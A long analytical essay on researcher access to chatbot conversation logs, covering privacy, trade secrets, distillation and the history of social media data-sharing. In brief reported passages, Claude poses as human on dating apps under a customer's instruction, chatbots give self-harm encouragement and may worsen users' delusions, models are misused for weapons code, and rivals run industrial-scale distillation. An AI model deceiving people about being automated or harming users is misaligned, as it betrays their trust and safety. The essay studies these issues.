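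Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed Character.AI's sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They said the company had promised never to sell the data, and the chats on offer included those of 2.1 million minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Officials told the court that some were explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). The company planned to hold the auction on 1 December. Constantin reported that the only bidder disclosed by late November had existed for one day before it was selected.

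A research archive could have the same problem. If a university centre loses its funding or a nonprofit closes, whoever takes over its servers will be someone users never agreed to trust.

### Why removing names is not enough

In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 people, mainly for researchers to use. It had replaced each username with a number, but all of one person's searches carried the same number. Two New York Times reporters identified one woman by reading her searches. Together, the searches showed where she lived, which surname she kept looking up and what she was worried about, though few of them would have identified her on their own. OpenAI cited the episode against the Times in its objection.

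The Center for Humane Technology's preferred form of access, in which researchers follow an anonymised user from session to session, would produce data with the same structure as AOL's. Each added session gives a reader more clues to the user's identity. Researchers would not put the data on the open web as AOL did, so far fewer people could try to identify someone, but a researcher could still recognise a neighbour.

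A single chat can be enough. Suppose a man writes:

"I teach Latin at the only secondary school on our island. My wife runs the pharmacy and we had twins in March. I've started drinking before lessons. How do I stop without the head finding out?"

Software that looks for names, addresses and phone numbers would find nothing to remove. Many people teach Latin and many have twins, but probably only one person fits the whole description, and everyone on the island knows him. A more aggressive filter could delete mentions of the island, Latin and the pharmacy, but a researcher judging the chatbot's answer would still need to know about the twins.

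Some would say that sharing a user's chats violates his privacy even if nobody can identify him. OpenAI told the court that its de-identification process removes names, contact details and numerical identifiers, but is not designed to remove private information such as medical details, confidential source code or trading strategies. The company also pointed out that the Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chatbot logs by arguing that they would reveal confidential journalism. OpenAI argued that the chats of people outside the lawsuit should get the same protection.

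### People who never opened the app

A user who agrees to let researchers read his chats cannot consent for the other people he mentions. If a man describes his wife's postnatal depression, her medical history enters the log without her knowledge, and anyone who identifies him also identifies her. Users also discuss their children, patients, employees and former partners, often because they cannot discuss the problem with the person concerned.

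Nobody has a neat solution to this. Researchers could in theory ask for the wife's consent, but that would mean telling her that her husband had been writing about her. Removing everything he wrote about other people would leave little of a conversation about a marriage. A US appeals court dealt with a similar problem in a 2010 wiretap case, which OpenAI cites. It held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to relevant calls, because the recordings included hundreds of innocent people. It added that a confidentiality order was not enough protection, since the order did not prevent the initial disclosure to the US financial regulator and the other parties in the case.

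However, the same objection could rule out research on diaries, letters and psychotherapy notes, which scholars study under ethical rules even though they are also full of people who never consented. The teacher's wife has a strong interest in researchers not repeating what they read about her. It is less clear that she has an equally strong interest in nobody reading it, especially if the chatbot gave her husband dangerous advice about her illness.

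### Consent and research under EU law

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever someone uses data about an identifiable person. It does not apply to truly anonymous data, but a chat like the teacher's would be very hard to make anonymous.

Under the GDPR, anyone using personal data needs a legal ground, and consent is only one of several. Valid consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. A user who clicked "accept" when opening a ChatGPT account has therefore not consented to a later study of alcohol and parenting.

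The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions, and prohibits its use unless an exception applies. One exception is the person's explicit consent. Another covers scientific research that is based on EU or national law and has suitable safeguards, so what researchers may do can differ between countries. Researchers cannot easily avoid health data by choosing a harmless topic, because a conversation about a lesson plan can turn into one about drinking.

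The GDPR also makes general allowances for research. Companies normally can't reuse personal data for an unrelated purpose, but the law treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. Researchers who obtain data from a company need not notify every person in it if that would take disproportionate effort. In return, they must use no more data than the study needs and, where possible, work with data that doesn't identify anyone.

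European law therefore does not let users or third parties veto research. The research exception is probably the only workable legal ground for using information about the teacher's wife, since asking her would reveal the secret. Supporters of access would call this a sensible balance that already governs studies of medical records. Opponents would answer that it lets scientists use the most intimate writing many people have ever produced without asking the people it describes.

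### An archive that police and litigants could search

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, warns that when a company stores a lot of data about its users, police and private litigants will eventually ask for it. It is particularly worried about bulk requests. An ordinary warrant names a suspect, but in a "reverse" warrant, police ask a company to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase or whose phone was near a certain place. Christakis describes the chatbot version as a warrant for anyone who entered a given prompt. EFF's examples of what people might type include how to get abortion pills and how to escape an abusive relationship.

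A research archive could be an even more convenient target for bulk requests than the AI companies EFF is writing about. OpenAI told the court that it compresses old conversations and cannot search their text without first decompressing billions of them, though the publishers accuse it of misrepresenting what it can search. Researchers would have to decompress the conversations and label them by topic to study them. If the labels included self-harm, drug use and immigration status, the researchers would have built much of the index needed to answer a bulk request. An archive might also keep a chat after the user deleted the original.

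Some safeguards can reduce this risk. If the archive contains no account details, police who find an interesting chat still have to go to the company to learn who wrote it. If researchers work inside the company's own systems, there is no second copy to demand. Some US health studies also have certificates of confidentiality, which protect identifiable data from compelled disclosure. EFF itself notes that courts are starting to find reverse warrants unconstitutional. But users can't know how a judge would rule on a future demand.

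That uncertainty could do harm even if no data leaks. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 users and found that doubts about privacy and security made them less willing to use AI tools, particularly when the stakes were high. A few had stopped using a tool. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the interviews did not test a research programme. Still, if the Latin teacher thought that scientists might read his question, he might not ask it. He would then go without the chatbot's help, and researchers would miss the kind of conversation they most needed to see.

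### Which readers, and under what rules

Supporters of access reply that strangers already read these conversations, as the reporting on Project Lily showed. They argue that it would be odd to let hundreds of contractors read prompts to improve a product but forbid a few scientists, supervised by an ethics board, to read them to find out whether the product hurts people. If strangers are going to read some of these chats anyway, the practical question is which readers to allow and which safeguards to impose on them.

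This is a good answer to a company that cites privacy only when outsiders ask for data. In November 2025, while fighting the Times, OpenAI described a long-term plan under which only the most serious risks would reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Less than a year later, it was hiring the Project Lily contractors.

It is a weaker answer to users, most of whom did not choose the present arrangement. Earlier research cited by Cao and colleagues found that people may not realise that a company's staff review conversations. Ten of the 21 participants in Cao and colleagues' own study took a tool's popularity as a sign that it protected their data. Users who did not know that staff were reading their chats have not agreed to let researchers read them too. According to Law360, the two users suing OpenAI object to outside reviewers reading chats without consent, and they could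 object to scientists on the same grounds.

Those users might prefer a chatbot whose conversations nobody else can read. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside hardware that Meta can't see into. Christakis points out that a company can't easily hand over a conversation it can't read, or lose it in a breach, but that it also can't step in to prevent harm. If most chatbots worked this way, the teacher's secret would be much safer, but scientists would depend on users to share conversations that had gone wrong. A user who trusted a bad answer would have no reason to report it.

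## The commercial case for keeping logs confidential

Companies also have commercial reasons for keeping logs closed. Rivals could use a chatbot's answers to train a competing model. Logs could reveal what a company plans to build and what hidden instructions it gives its chatbot. They also contain business customers' secrets, as well as evidence of harm that can lead to lawsuits and bad press. A company can call all of this confidential, but a safeguard that keeps answers from rivals may not reduce the risk of lawsuits.

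### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can do it with the answers in another company's logs. In an early example that Nicholas describes, researchers at UC Berkeley further trained Meta's LLaMA model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The training cost $300, and Nicholas reports that the resulting model, Vicuna, achieved about 90% of GPT-4's performance. That figure is probably generous, because a model can pick up the style of good answers more easily than the ability to work them out. Still, a research sample could easily contain 70,000 conversations.

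In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from US models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. A White House memo had said in April that such copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Copies that are nearly as good can still take many customers from the originals because they are cheaper.

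The number of exchanges alone does not distinguish copying from research. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The company later attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba between May and July 2026, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The messages in the Stanford study come to roughly 196,000 exchanges, if each user message got one reply. Alibaba, at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would have collected that many in under two hours, but the Stanford total is still larger than the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

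The commercial risk of sharing logs depends partly on their content. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, with prompts that repeated the same structure thousands of times. A rival would learn little about these skills from long conversations between GPT-4o and people who believed it was conscious. Logs of chatbots helping programmers would be riskier to share. The three agencies also listed customer-service dialogue and creative writing among the skills that Chinese companies had copied, so some everyday conversations would be useful to a rival too.

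There is already a market for chatbot conversation logs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), some labs bought transcripts from resellers, who had often saved them without the users' knowledge. Others secretly sent their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data. A company therefore has reason to worry that someone could leak a research archive.

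Old logs are less attractive to competitors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Researchers could accept conversations with a model that the company has since replaced. These would be good enough for many studies, such as one of whether the 2025 update to GPT-4o made users' delusions worse, but they wouldn't help researchers check the model people are using now.

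For current models, researchers could work in a secure research environment, a controlled computer system in which they analyse data they cannot copy out. A dishonest researcher could photograph a few conversations on the screen, but could hardly photograph 150,000. The operator would have to check everything that leaves the system, including any models, because training a small model on the transcripts and exporting it would be distillation. Hackers might also break in, but a rival could get answers more easily by opening accounts and asking the chatbot, as the Chinese companies allegedly did. The threat of distillation therefore justifies refusing to send researchers a copy of the logs, but is a much weaker reason for refusing to let them work under supervision.

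### Product plans and hidden instructions

A rival could also learn from logs without training a model on them. If a company were testing an unannounced tutoring feature on 1% of its users, the metadata would show an unfamiliar version name, and the conversations would show what the feature does and whether students like it. Logs may also include the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's first message, which the company may have spent months refining. Scores from safety software could show an attacker which wordings get past it.

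The company could remove most of this information, or delay its release, without much harm to research. A psychologist comparing two versions of a chatbot has to know which version produced each reply, but not the engineers' names for the versions. She can usually do without conversations from a feature that hasn't launched.

Hidden instructions are harder to leave out of a research sample, because they sometimes cause the harm. Anthropic describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The apps were advertised as fully human, but most of the profiles were Claude playing invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions told Claude never to reveal that it was automated. If Anthropic had removed those instructions from a research sample, a reader would have seen a chatbot pretending to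 be human without knowing that a customer had told it to. A researcher could read such instructions inside the secure environment and describe them in a paper without quoting them.

The access a company gives its business partners is a fair test of how much secrecy it needs. In *The Accountability Paradox* (2026), Burnat and Davidson examined four social media platforms and found that researchers lost access while commercial partners kept extensive access. They concluded that the barriers were institutional, not technical. A company that relies on its contractors' duty of confidentiality could ask researchers to accept a similar duty covering its product plans, as long as they remained free to publish findings about harm.

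### Business customers' secrets

Employees paste source code and confidential business data into chatbots, as Nicholas notes. Anthropic's own investigations show how much a reader can learn from chatbot logs. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also found a scientist who had used Claude to write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme while deliberately keeping the names of the toxins and viral proteins vague. A drug company using Claude for its own research would not want an outside scientist to be able to read its conversations in the same way, even though few people would object to Anthropic looking for misuse.

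The simplest way to protect business customers' confidentiality is to leave their accounts out of research samples, as Anthropic did in its pilot with outside researchers. Nicholas also limited his proposals to consumer products, partly because of trade secrets. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no logs, so it would have none to share.

This would not remove every secret, because people also use personal accounts for work. It would also hide some of the harms the public has most reason to care about. Nicholas mentions that the health insurer Oscar used OpenAI's technology to build a claims assistant. A patient whose records such an assistant misread might have no chatbot account and no transcript to donate. The dating apps would have been missing too, because the studio used Claude through its developer interface. For these uses, researchers would need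 the business customer's permission, or a regulator would have to inspect the customer directly.

### Evidence of harm

Companies also fear what researchers would find. Nicholas lists reputational damage among the main risks to companies, since a study might show that a chatbot causes harm or works less well than advertised. This concern can be reasonable. A product as popular as ChatGPT will produce thousands of terrible conversations even if it is very safe, and journalists or jurors may focus on the worst transcript without considering how rare it is.

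Trade secret law is a poor fit for the fear that releasing logs will hurt sales. US courts have traditionally treated a trade secret as information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who don't know it, such as an unpublished training method. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to kill himself doesn't qualify, because competitors gain no useful know-how by reading it. If sales fall after it becomes public, that is because customers have learned something about the product.

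Pesticide makers fought a similar dispute in the 1970s and 1980s, when they wanted to keep secret the results of safety tests they had to submit to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Third Circuit's *Chevron Chemical Company, Appellant, v. Douglas M. Costle* (1981) records the company's argument that proving a product safe and effective could cost more than the research behind the chemical, which would make the test results as valuable as the formula.

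In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA could disclose safety data submitted after September 1978 without taking the company's property. Disclosing trade secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978 might count as a taking under certain conditions. The difference depended partly on what a company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Lee (1984), then U.S. Solicitor General, had pointed out in a brief that the pesticide law preserved trade secret protection for formulas and manufacturing processes.

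Lawmakers could make a similar distinction for chatbots by requiring companies to disclose evidence of harm while protecting their training methods. A law that covered only future logs would probably be easier to defend in court than one that also covered logs collected under a promise of secrecy. The comparison is limited because pesticide makers submitted tests to get permission to sell their products, and those tests did not contain customers' private conversations. Chevron's argument about cost also applies here to some extent. If a company pays clinicians to label thousands of dangerous replies, a rival could use the labelled set to make its own chatbot safer without paying for the work. The company could keep that set confidential and still disclose how often its chatbot failed.

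Even if the law protected all of this from competitors, companies would still have to worry about lawsuits. Lawyers for Adam Raine's family used OpenAI's self-harm flags on his messages to argue that the company had been warned. They could not have done so if OpenAI had never scored the messages. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that their company should track fewer risks or write less down.

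A company also takes a risk by not measuring, because a plaintiff can argue that it should have looked. Lawsuits do not always stop companies from measuring or publishing; OpenAI, for example, published its estimates of users in crisis after the Raine family had sued it. It is hard to know how often lawsuits do stop companies, because when a company decides not to run an analysis, there is nothing for outsiders to find.

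US hospitals face the same problem, and the law gives them partial protection. If a hospital analyses its mistakes for a recognised patient-safety organisation, lawyers generally cannot use the analysis in court, but they can still get the patient's medical records. A similar rule for AI companies could protect their safety studies and leave the conversations available to a family that sues. Under such a rule, the Raines would still have had Adam's chats, but they might have lost the flags, depending on how lawmakers wrote it.

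### How terms of service restrict outside research

Companies can also use their terms of service to limit research that never touches their logs. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic prohibited using its models to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI prohibited classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and required its approval for national security uses, though the team found no direct link for requesting it. All five companies prohibited abusing the platform, which often included getting around safeguards.

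These rules have sensible purposes, but they also restrict researchers. Suppose a psychologist has 200 donated chat histories and wants Claude to mark the messages in which users sound desperate. She has to guess whether her study counts as a medical or safety reason. A colleague who tests how easily a teenager could get a chatbot to bypass its safeguards may break the rules by running the test.

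A company's terms of service can also affect what users may donate. When Nicholas compared companies' terms in 2024, OpenAI let users own ChatGPT's replies, while Cohere, another AI company, kept the rights to its model's output. He warns that researchers may abandon a project because they cannot afford to defend against even a frivolous lawsuit. Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers, so we cannot tell from their comparison how often this happens.

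They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would allow genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under ethical oversight. It would work only if companies adopted it, and they could presumably drop it later. A law protecting good-faith researchers would go further, and could stop a company from suing them or closing their accounts for testing its chatbot or collecting conversations with users' consent. Nicholas would also protect companies that allow such tools from liability for mishandling users' data, so that they could not use privacy law as an excuse. None of these measures would give researchers access to the companies' own logs.

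The law would need to define good faith carefully, because distillers could pose as scientists. According to Anthropic, people most often set up fraudulent accounts through education accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations. Lawmakers could protect only researchers with a named institution and ethics approval, and exclude anyone training a competing model. A limit on volume would also help. The SIM-VAIL audit would fit under a low limit, but Transluce's much larger evaluation would need an exception.

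### The cost of publishing first

Some companies publish evidence of misuse voluntarily. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to do so, and that its reports can help other developers recognise similar abuse and give governments a clearer view of new threats. Openness may also be good for business, since a hospital choosing a chatbot might reasonably prefer a company that reports its problems to one that claims to have none.

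In the short term, though, the company that publishes gets the bad headlines. After Anthropic's September 2026 report, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that the company had detected the operations and shut them down. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* said in the rest of its headline that the model had coded air-defence suppression tools aimed at Taiwan. Someone who saw only that headline might conclude that Claude was unusually dangerous, when it showed only that Anthropic had looked for misuse and published what it found. The dating-app studio had also used other companies' models. Anthropic informed those companies but did not name them, so its own model was the only one readers could connect with the scheme.

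Voluntary reports can also make a company look good. Anthropic chose which cases to describe and said they were notable examples rather than typical misuse, so nobody can use them to calculate how often Claude is misused. It also reported that its most capable models appeared in only one of the cases, which involved distillation. That is useful information, but it also helps Anthropic market its models.

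If every large company had to report the same information on the same day, none would be put at a disadvantage by reporting first. The reports would also have to show how thoroughly each company had looked for misuse, because a company with good detection software will find more than one that barely checks.

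## What happened when social media companies controlled researcher access

Social media companies have given outside scientists data since about 2010, nearly always on terms that the companies set and could change. Chatbot companies that share data voluntarily today do so on much the same terms, so the social media record is the best evidence of how well such arrangements work. Scientists have produced some excellent research under them, but have also had to abandon projects and, in one case, were given a dataset missing half of Facebook's US users.

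### Cambridge Analytica

Early research relied on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let an outside program request data from a platform. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues write in *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) that companies designed APIs mainly for commercial users, such as a business that wanted to upload its YouTube videos automatically. Researchers still benefited greatly from them. Twitter's API was free and open to anyone, and from 2021 academics on a special track could collect up to 10 million posts a month (Burnat and Davidson).

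Facebook's API allowed more dangerous access, because for years it let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data this way through a personality quiz. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz, but Facebook later estimated that the app might have collected data on up to 87 million people, most of them friends who had not taken it. Kogan supplied data through a company he had set up to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

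After newspapers exposed this in March 2018, Facebook restricted its API so heavily that, according to Mimizuka and colleagues, researchers could no longer collect its data systematically without breaking its terms of service. Facebook had good reason to act, since it could not control what Kogan did with his copy. But by its own account it had stopped apps from collecting friends' data several years earlier, so the new restrictions mostly affected people who weren't doing what Kogan had done, including scientists who lost their data and had nobody to appeal to.

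### Social Science One

The same year, Facebook agreed to let a new nonprofit, Social Science One, vet researchers' requests for data, so that the company would not choose who got it. Gary King, a social scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded the nonprofit. Charities contributed $11 million for grants, according to Stanford Law School's *Researchers Finally Get Access To Data On Facebook’s Role In Political Discourse*. The first dataset would cover web links shared on Facebook, with the number of users who had seen, clicked and shared each one. King and Persily expected the work to take two months, but it took 20 months.

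Part of the delay was legal. Social Science One said that Facebook had to comply with the GDPR and with a settlement it had reached with the US Federal Trade Commission (Poynter, 2019). *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019) quoted the funders as saying that the 83 scholars they had selected for grants had received only part of the promised data, and that some could not complete their research at all. In December 2019, the project's leaders complained in *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* that Facebook had released only a "light" version of the data, with very little scientific value. Social Science One called the situation "untenable" and said that its funders had begun to withdraw.

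Facebook delivered the full dataset in February 2020. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. Nayak (2020) reported in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* that it went to 60 researchers at 30 universities.

To protect users, Facebook had added random noise to the figures, using differential privacy, and left out links with fewer than 100 public shares. Both measures made the data harder to use. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* explains that if researchers ignore the noise, a real effect can look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reversed, and offers methods to correct for this.

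The missing links also greatly distorted the data. In a 2022 addendum to an earlier study, Allen, Mobius and colleagues compared the dataset with figures from the audience-measurement company Nielsen for December 2018. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the Nielsen figures but 10% in the original dataset. False stories tend to get more public shares per view than other links, so they passed the threshold of 100 public shares more often.

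Some of that gap was Facebook's mistake. In September 2021 the company told researchers that it had accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, who were about half of the total. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had found that the data did not match Facebook's own report on its most widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reported that Facebook apologised by email and on a call with 47 people. Input's *Facebook fed researchers super incomplete data* reported that researchers had lost months of work, and that one person on the call feared for students' doctorates.

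When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with the corrected data, the share of clicks on fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably not deliberate. But researchers had used the data for well over a year before anybody noticed, and Giglietto could catch the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures.

### The Ad Observatory

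Other researchers got their data from users instead. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) ran the Ad Observatory, a project in which thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook's public library of political ads left out much of the information on how advertisers had chosen their audiences, but the extension could record some of it.

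In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from its own research tools. Facebook said the extension broke its rules on automated data collection and gathered information about people who had not installed it. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Facebook also cited its settlement with the FTC, but the FTC told the company that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, as Input reported.

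After what Kogan had done with his data-collection tool, Facebook had some reason to be nervous about another academic's. But the Ad Observatory's volunteers chose to share the ads they saw, and the project did not collect their friends' profiles. The dispute showed that a company can obstruct research even when users supply the data, if the researchers need an account with that company.

### The 2020 election studies

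To study the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook kept the data inside the company and invited academics to work with its own researchers. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of NYU led the academics and chose 15 others (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). At the launch, Facebook (2020) promised that the team would register its hypotheses in advance, publish in open-access journals and give other researchers de-identified data to check the results.

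Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, paid for the 2020 US election research, but the academics took no money from the company. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block any results. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for more than 500 hours and described it to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta's researchers ran the analyses. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on individual users. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the team invent new features to test.

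Nyhan and colleagues tested whether Facebook makes people more polarised by showing them so much content from others who share their politics. They recruited 23,377 consenting users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this half saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half. The treated users also saw less uncivil language and less content from repeat spreaders of misinformation.

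Surveys after the election found no measurable difference in their opinions on any of eight measures, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Nyhan and colleagues caution that three months is a short time, and that seeing fewer like-minded posts might not undo the effects of years of seeing them.

The other experiments had similar results. Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic Facebook feed with one that showed the newest posts first. These users saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Neither this change, nor removing reshared posts, nor paying people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks significantly affected polarisation.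 Iyer reports that people who stayed off Facebook knew less about recent news, but were slightly better at recognising false claims and felt a little better.

No outside team could have run these experiments, because only Meta could change thousands of people's feeds and measure what they saw. The experiments are the best argument for voluntary cooperation, and Wagner considered them rigorous and trustworthy. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, he also found that Meta mostly kept its promises. Yet he concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission".

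One of his reasons was that the academics could only ask for data they knew about. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, because another team on the project had some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. The paper went ahead without the data.

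Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. The order was defensible, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in prestigious journals. But it meant that in July 2023 journalists mostly reported that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation, when at least a dozen papers were still to come.

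Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and the journal *Science* also objected. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, and the academics could delay it but not change it. Meta defended the arrangement in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), saying that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and did not answer to the company. Wagner's account largely supports this for the writing of the papers, but he did not consider the project as a whole independent, because Meta decided what data the academics could see and what they could test.

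### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

A more serious problem emerged in 2024, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 temporary changes Meta made to Facebook's algorithm around the 2020 election. These "break-glass" measures were meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had compared the newest-first feed with Facebook's algorithm, so for part of the study they were comparing it with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

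Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed. Using the Social Science One dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency period. If the emergency measures caused all of that drop, applied throughout the experiment, and left the newest-first feed unchanged, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, roughly half the published difference. The true correction is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods only partly overlapped. There may also have been a surge of election misinformation that hid some of the measures' effect.

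The results on polarisation are harder to dismiss, because Facebook's algorithm arranged the feeds of both groups in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, so the comparison was still fair. But the experiment ran on the same dates, and reducing like-minded posts might have had a different effect in an ordinary month, with more misinformation in the feed.

There is no sign that Meta made the changes to influence the research, and they weren't secret, since Bagchi and colleagues learned of them from press coverage and a congressional investigation. But scientists had to register their plans in advance, while platforms don't have to register algorithm changes, so Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company that knew of a study could improve its algorithm just until the study was over.

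Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. In December 2024, the project published a paper on the emergency measures themselves. It reported that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, and its team credited the measures, according to Iyer. Meta's cooperation therefore helped show how well the measures worked, but more than a year after the first papers were published.

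The argument has since shifted to who controlled the science. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two academics from the project, rejected a claim that they had let Meta control how they coded their variables, but agreed that companies should not have so much power over data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

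Nyhan and colleagues' paper partly supports each side. They disclose that an internal Facebook model estimated which users were liberal or conservative, and they report tests of that model. Other scientists can apply to a University of Michigan archive for the study's de-identified data, but they can't rebuild the model from Facebook's raw data or repeat the experiment without Meta. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the experiment won't be repeated, because the company's circumstances and priorities have changed. Even Bagchi and colleagues' criticism depended on data that Meta had chosen to release. When they wrote, Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to run the same check on the 2024 election.

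### After free access ended

In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), the company ended free access to its API. Burnat and Davidson report that a million posts a month now cost $5,000. At that rate, the 10 million posts academics could previously collect for free would cost $50,000. Many projects stopped, including Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts. Reddit began charging for its data the same year. In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

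Mimizuka and colleagues think the companies restricted access partly because posts had become valuable for training language models. Nothing suggests that the companies were trying to stop a particular study. Scientists can lose their data for commercial reasons even if nobody at the company objects to their research.

By then the EU's Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data, but the platforms still decided who qualified. Mimizuka and colleagues collected 180 survey responses from researchers and then interviewed 19 people between October 2024 and February 2025. At the time of the survey, TikTok had rejected 10 of 21 applications and accepted none. X had accepted nine of 31 and rejected nine. Meta had accepted six of 19 applications for its Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle. Most other applicants were still waiting. The sample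 wasn't representative, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but several interviewees described the same obstacles.

X turned down a computer scientist who wanted to study hate speech because it said her project was outside the law's scope. She disagreed but found no way to contest the decision. TikTok rejected researchers who did not work at universities, although the law does not require them to. Meta's Content Library covered Facebook pages only if they had at least 15,000 followers or likes, which excluded many pages that matter in a small country.

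Researchers who got access did not always get good data. One media researcher asked TikTok's API for a politician's videos from a single month and received 10. He counted 12 on the politician's profile, ran the request again and received nine. Another interviewee complained that companies were always designing tools for "last year's research", because they offered the data that earlier studies had used rather than what researchers might need to answer new questions.

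Some researchers now copy web pages automatically, although this often breaks a platform's terms of service, while others buy data from vendors or reuse old collections. A few saw a benefit in losing cheap Twitter data, which had encouraged scientists to treat Twitter as if it were the whole internet. The loss made them consider other platforms and smaller, more careful studies.

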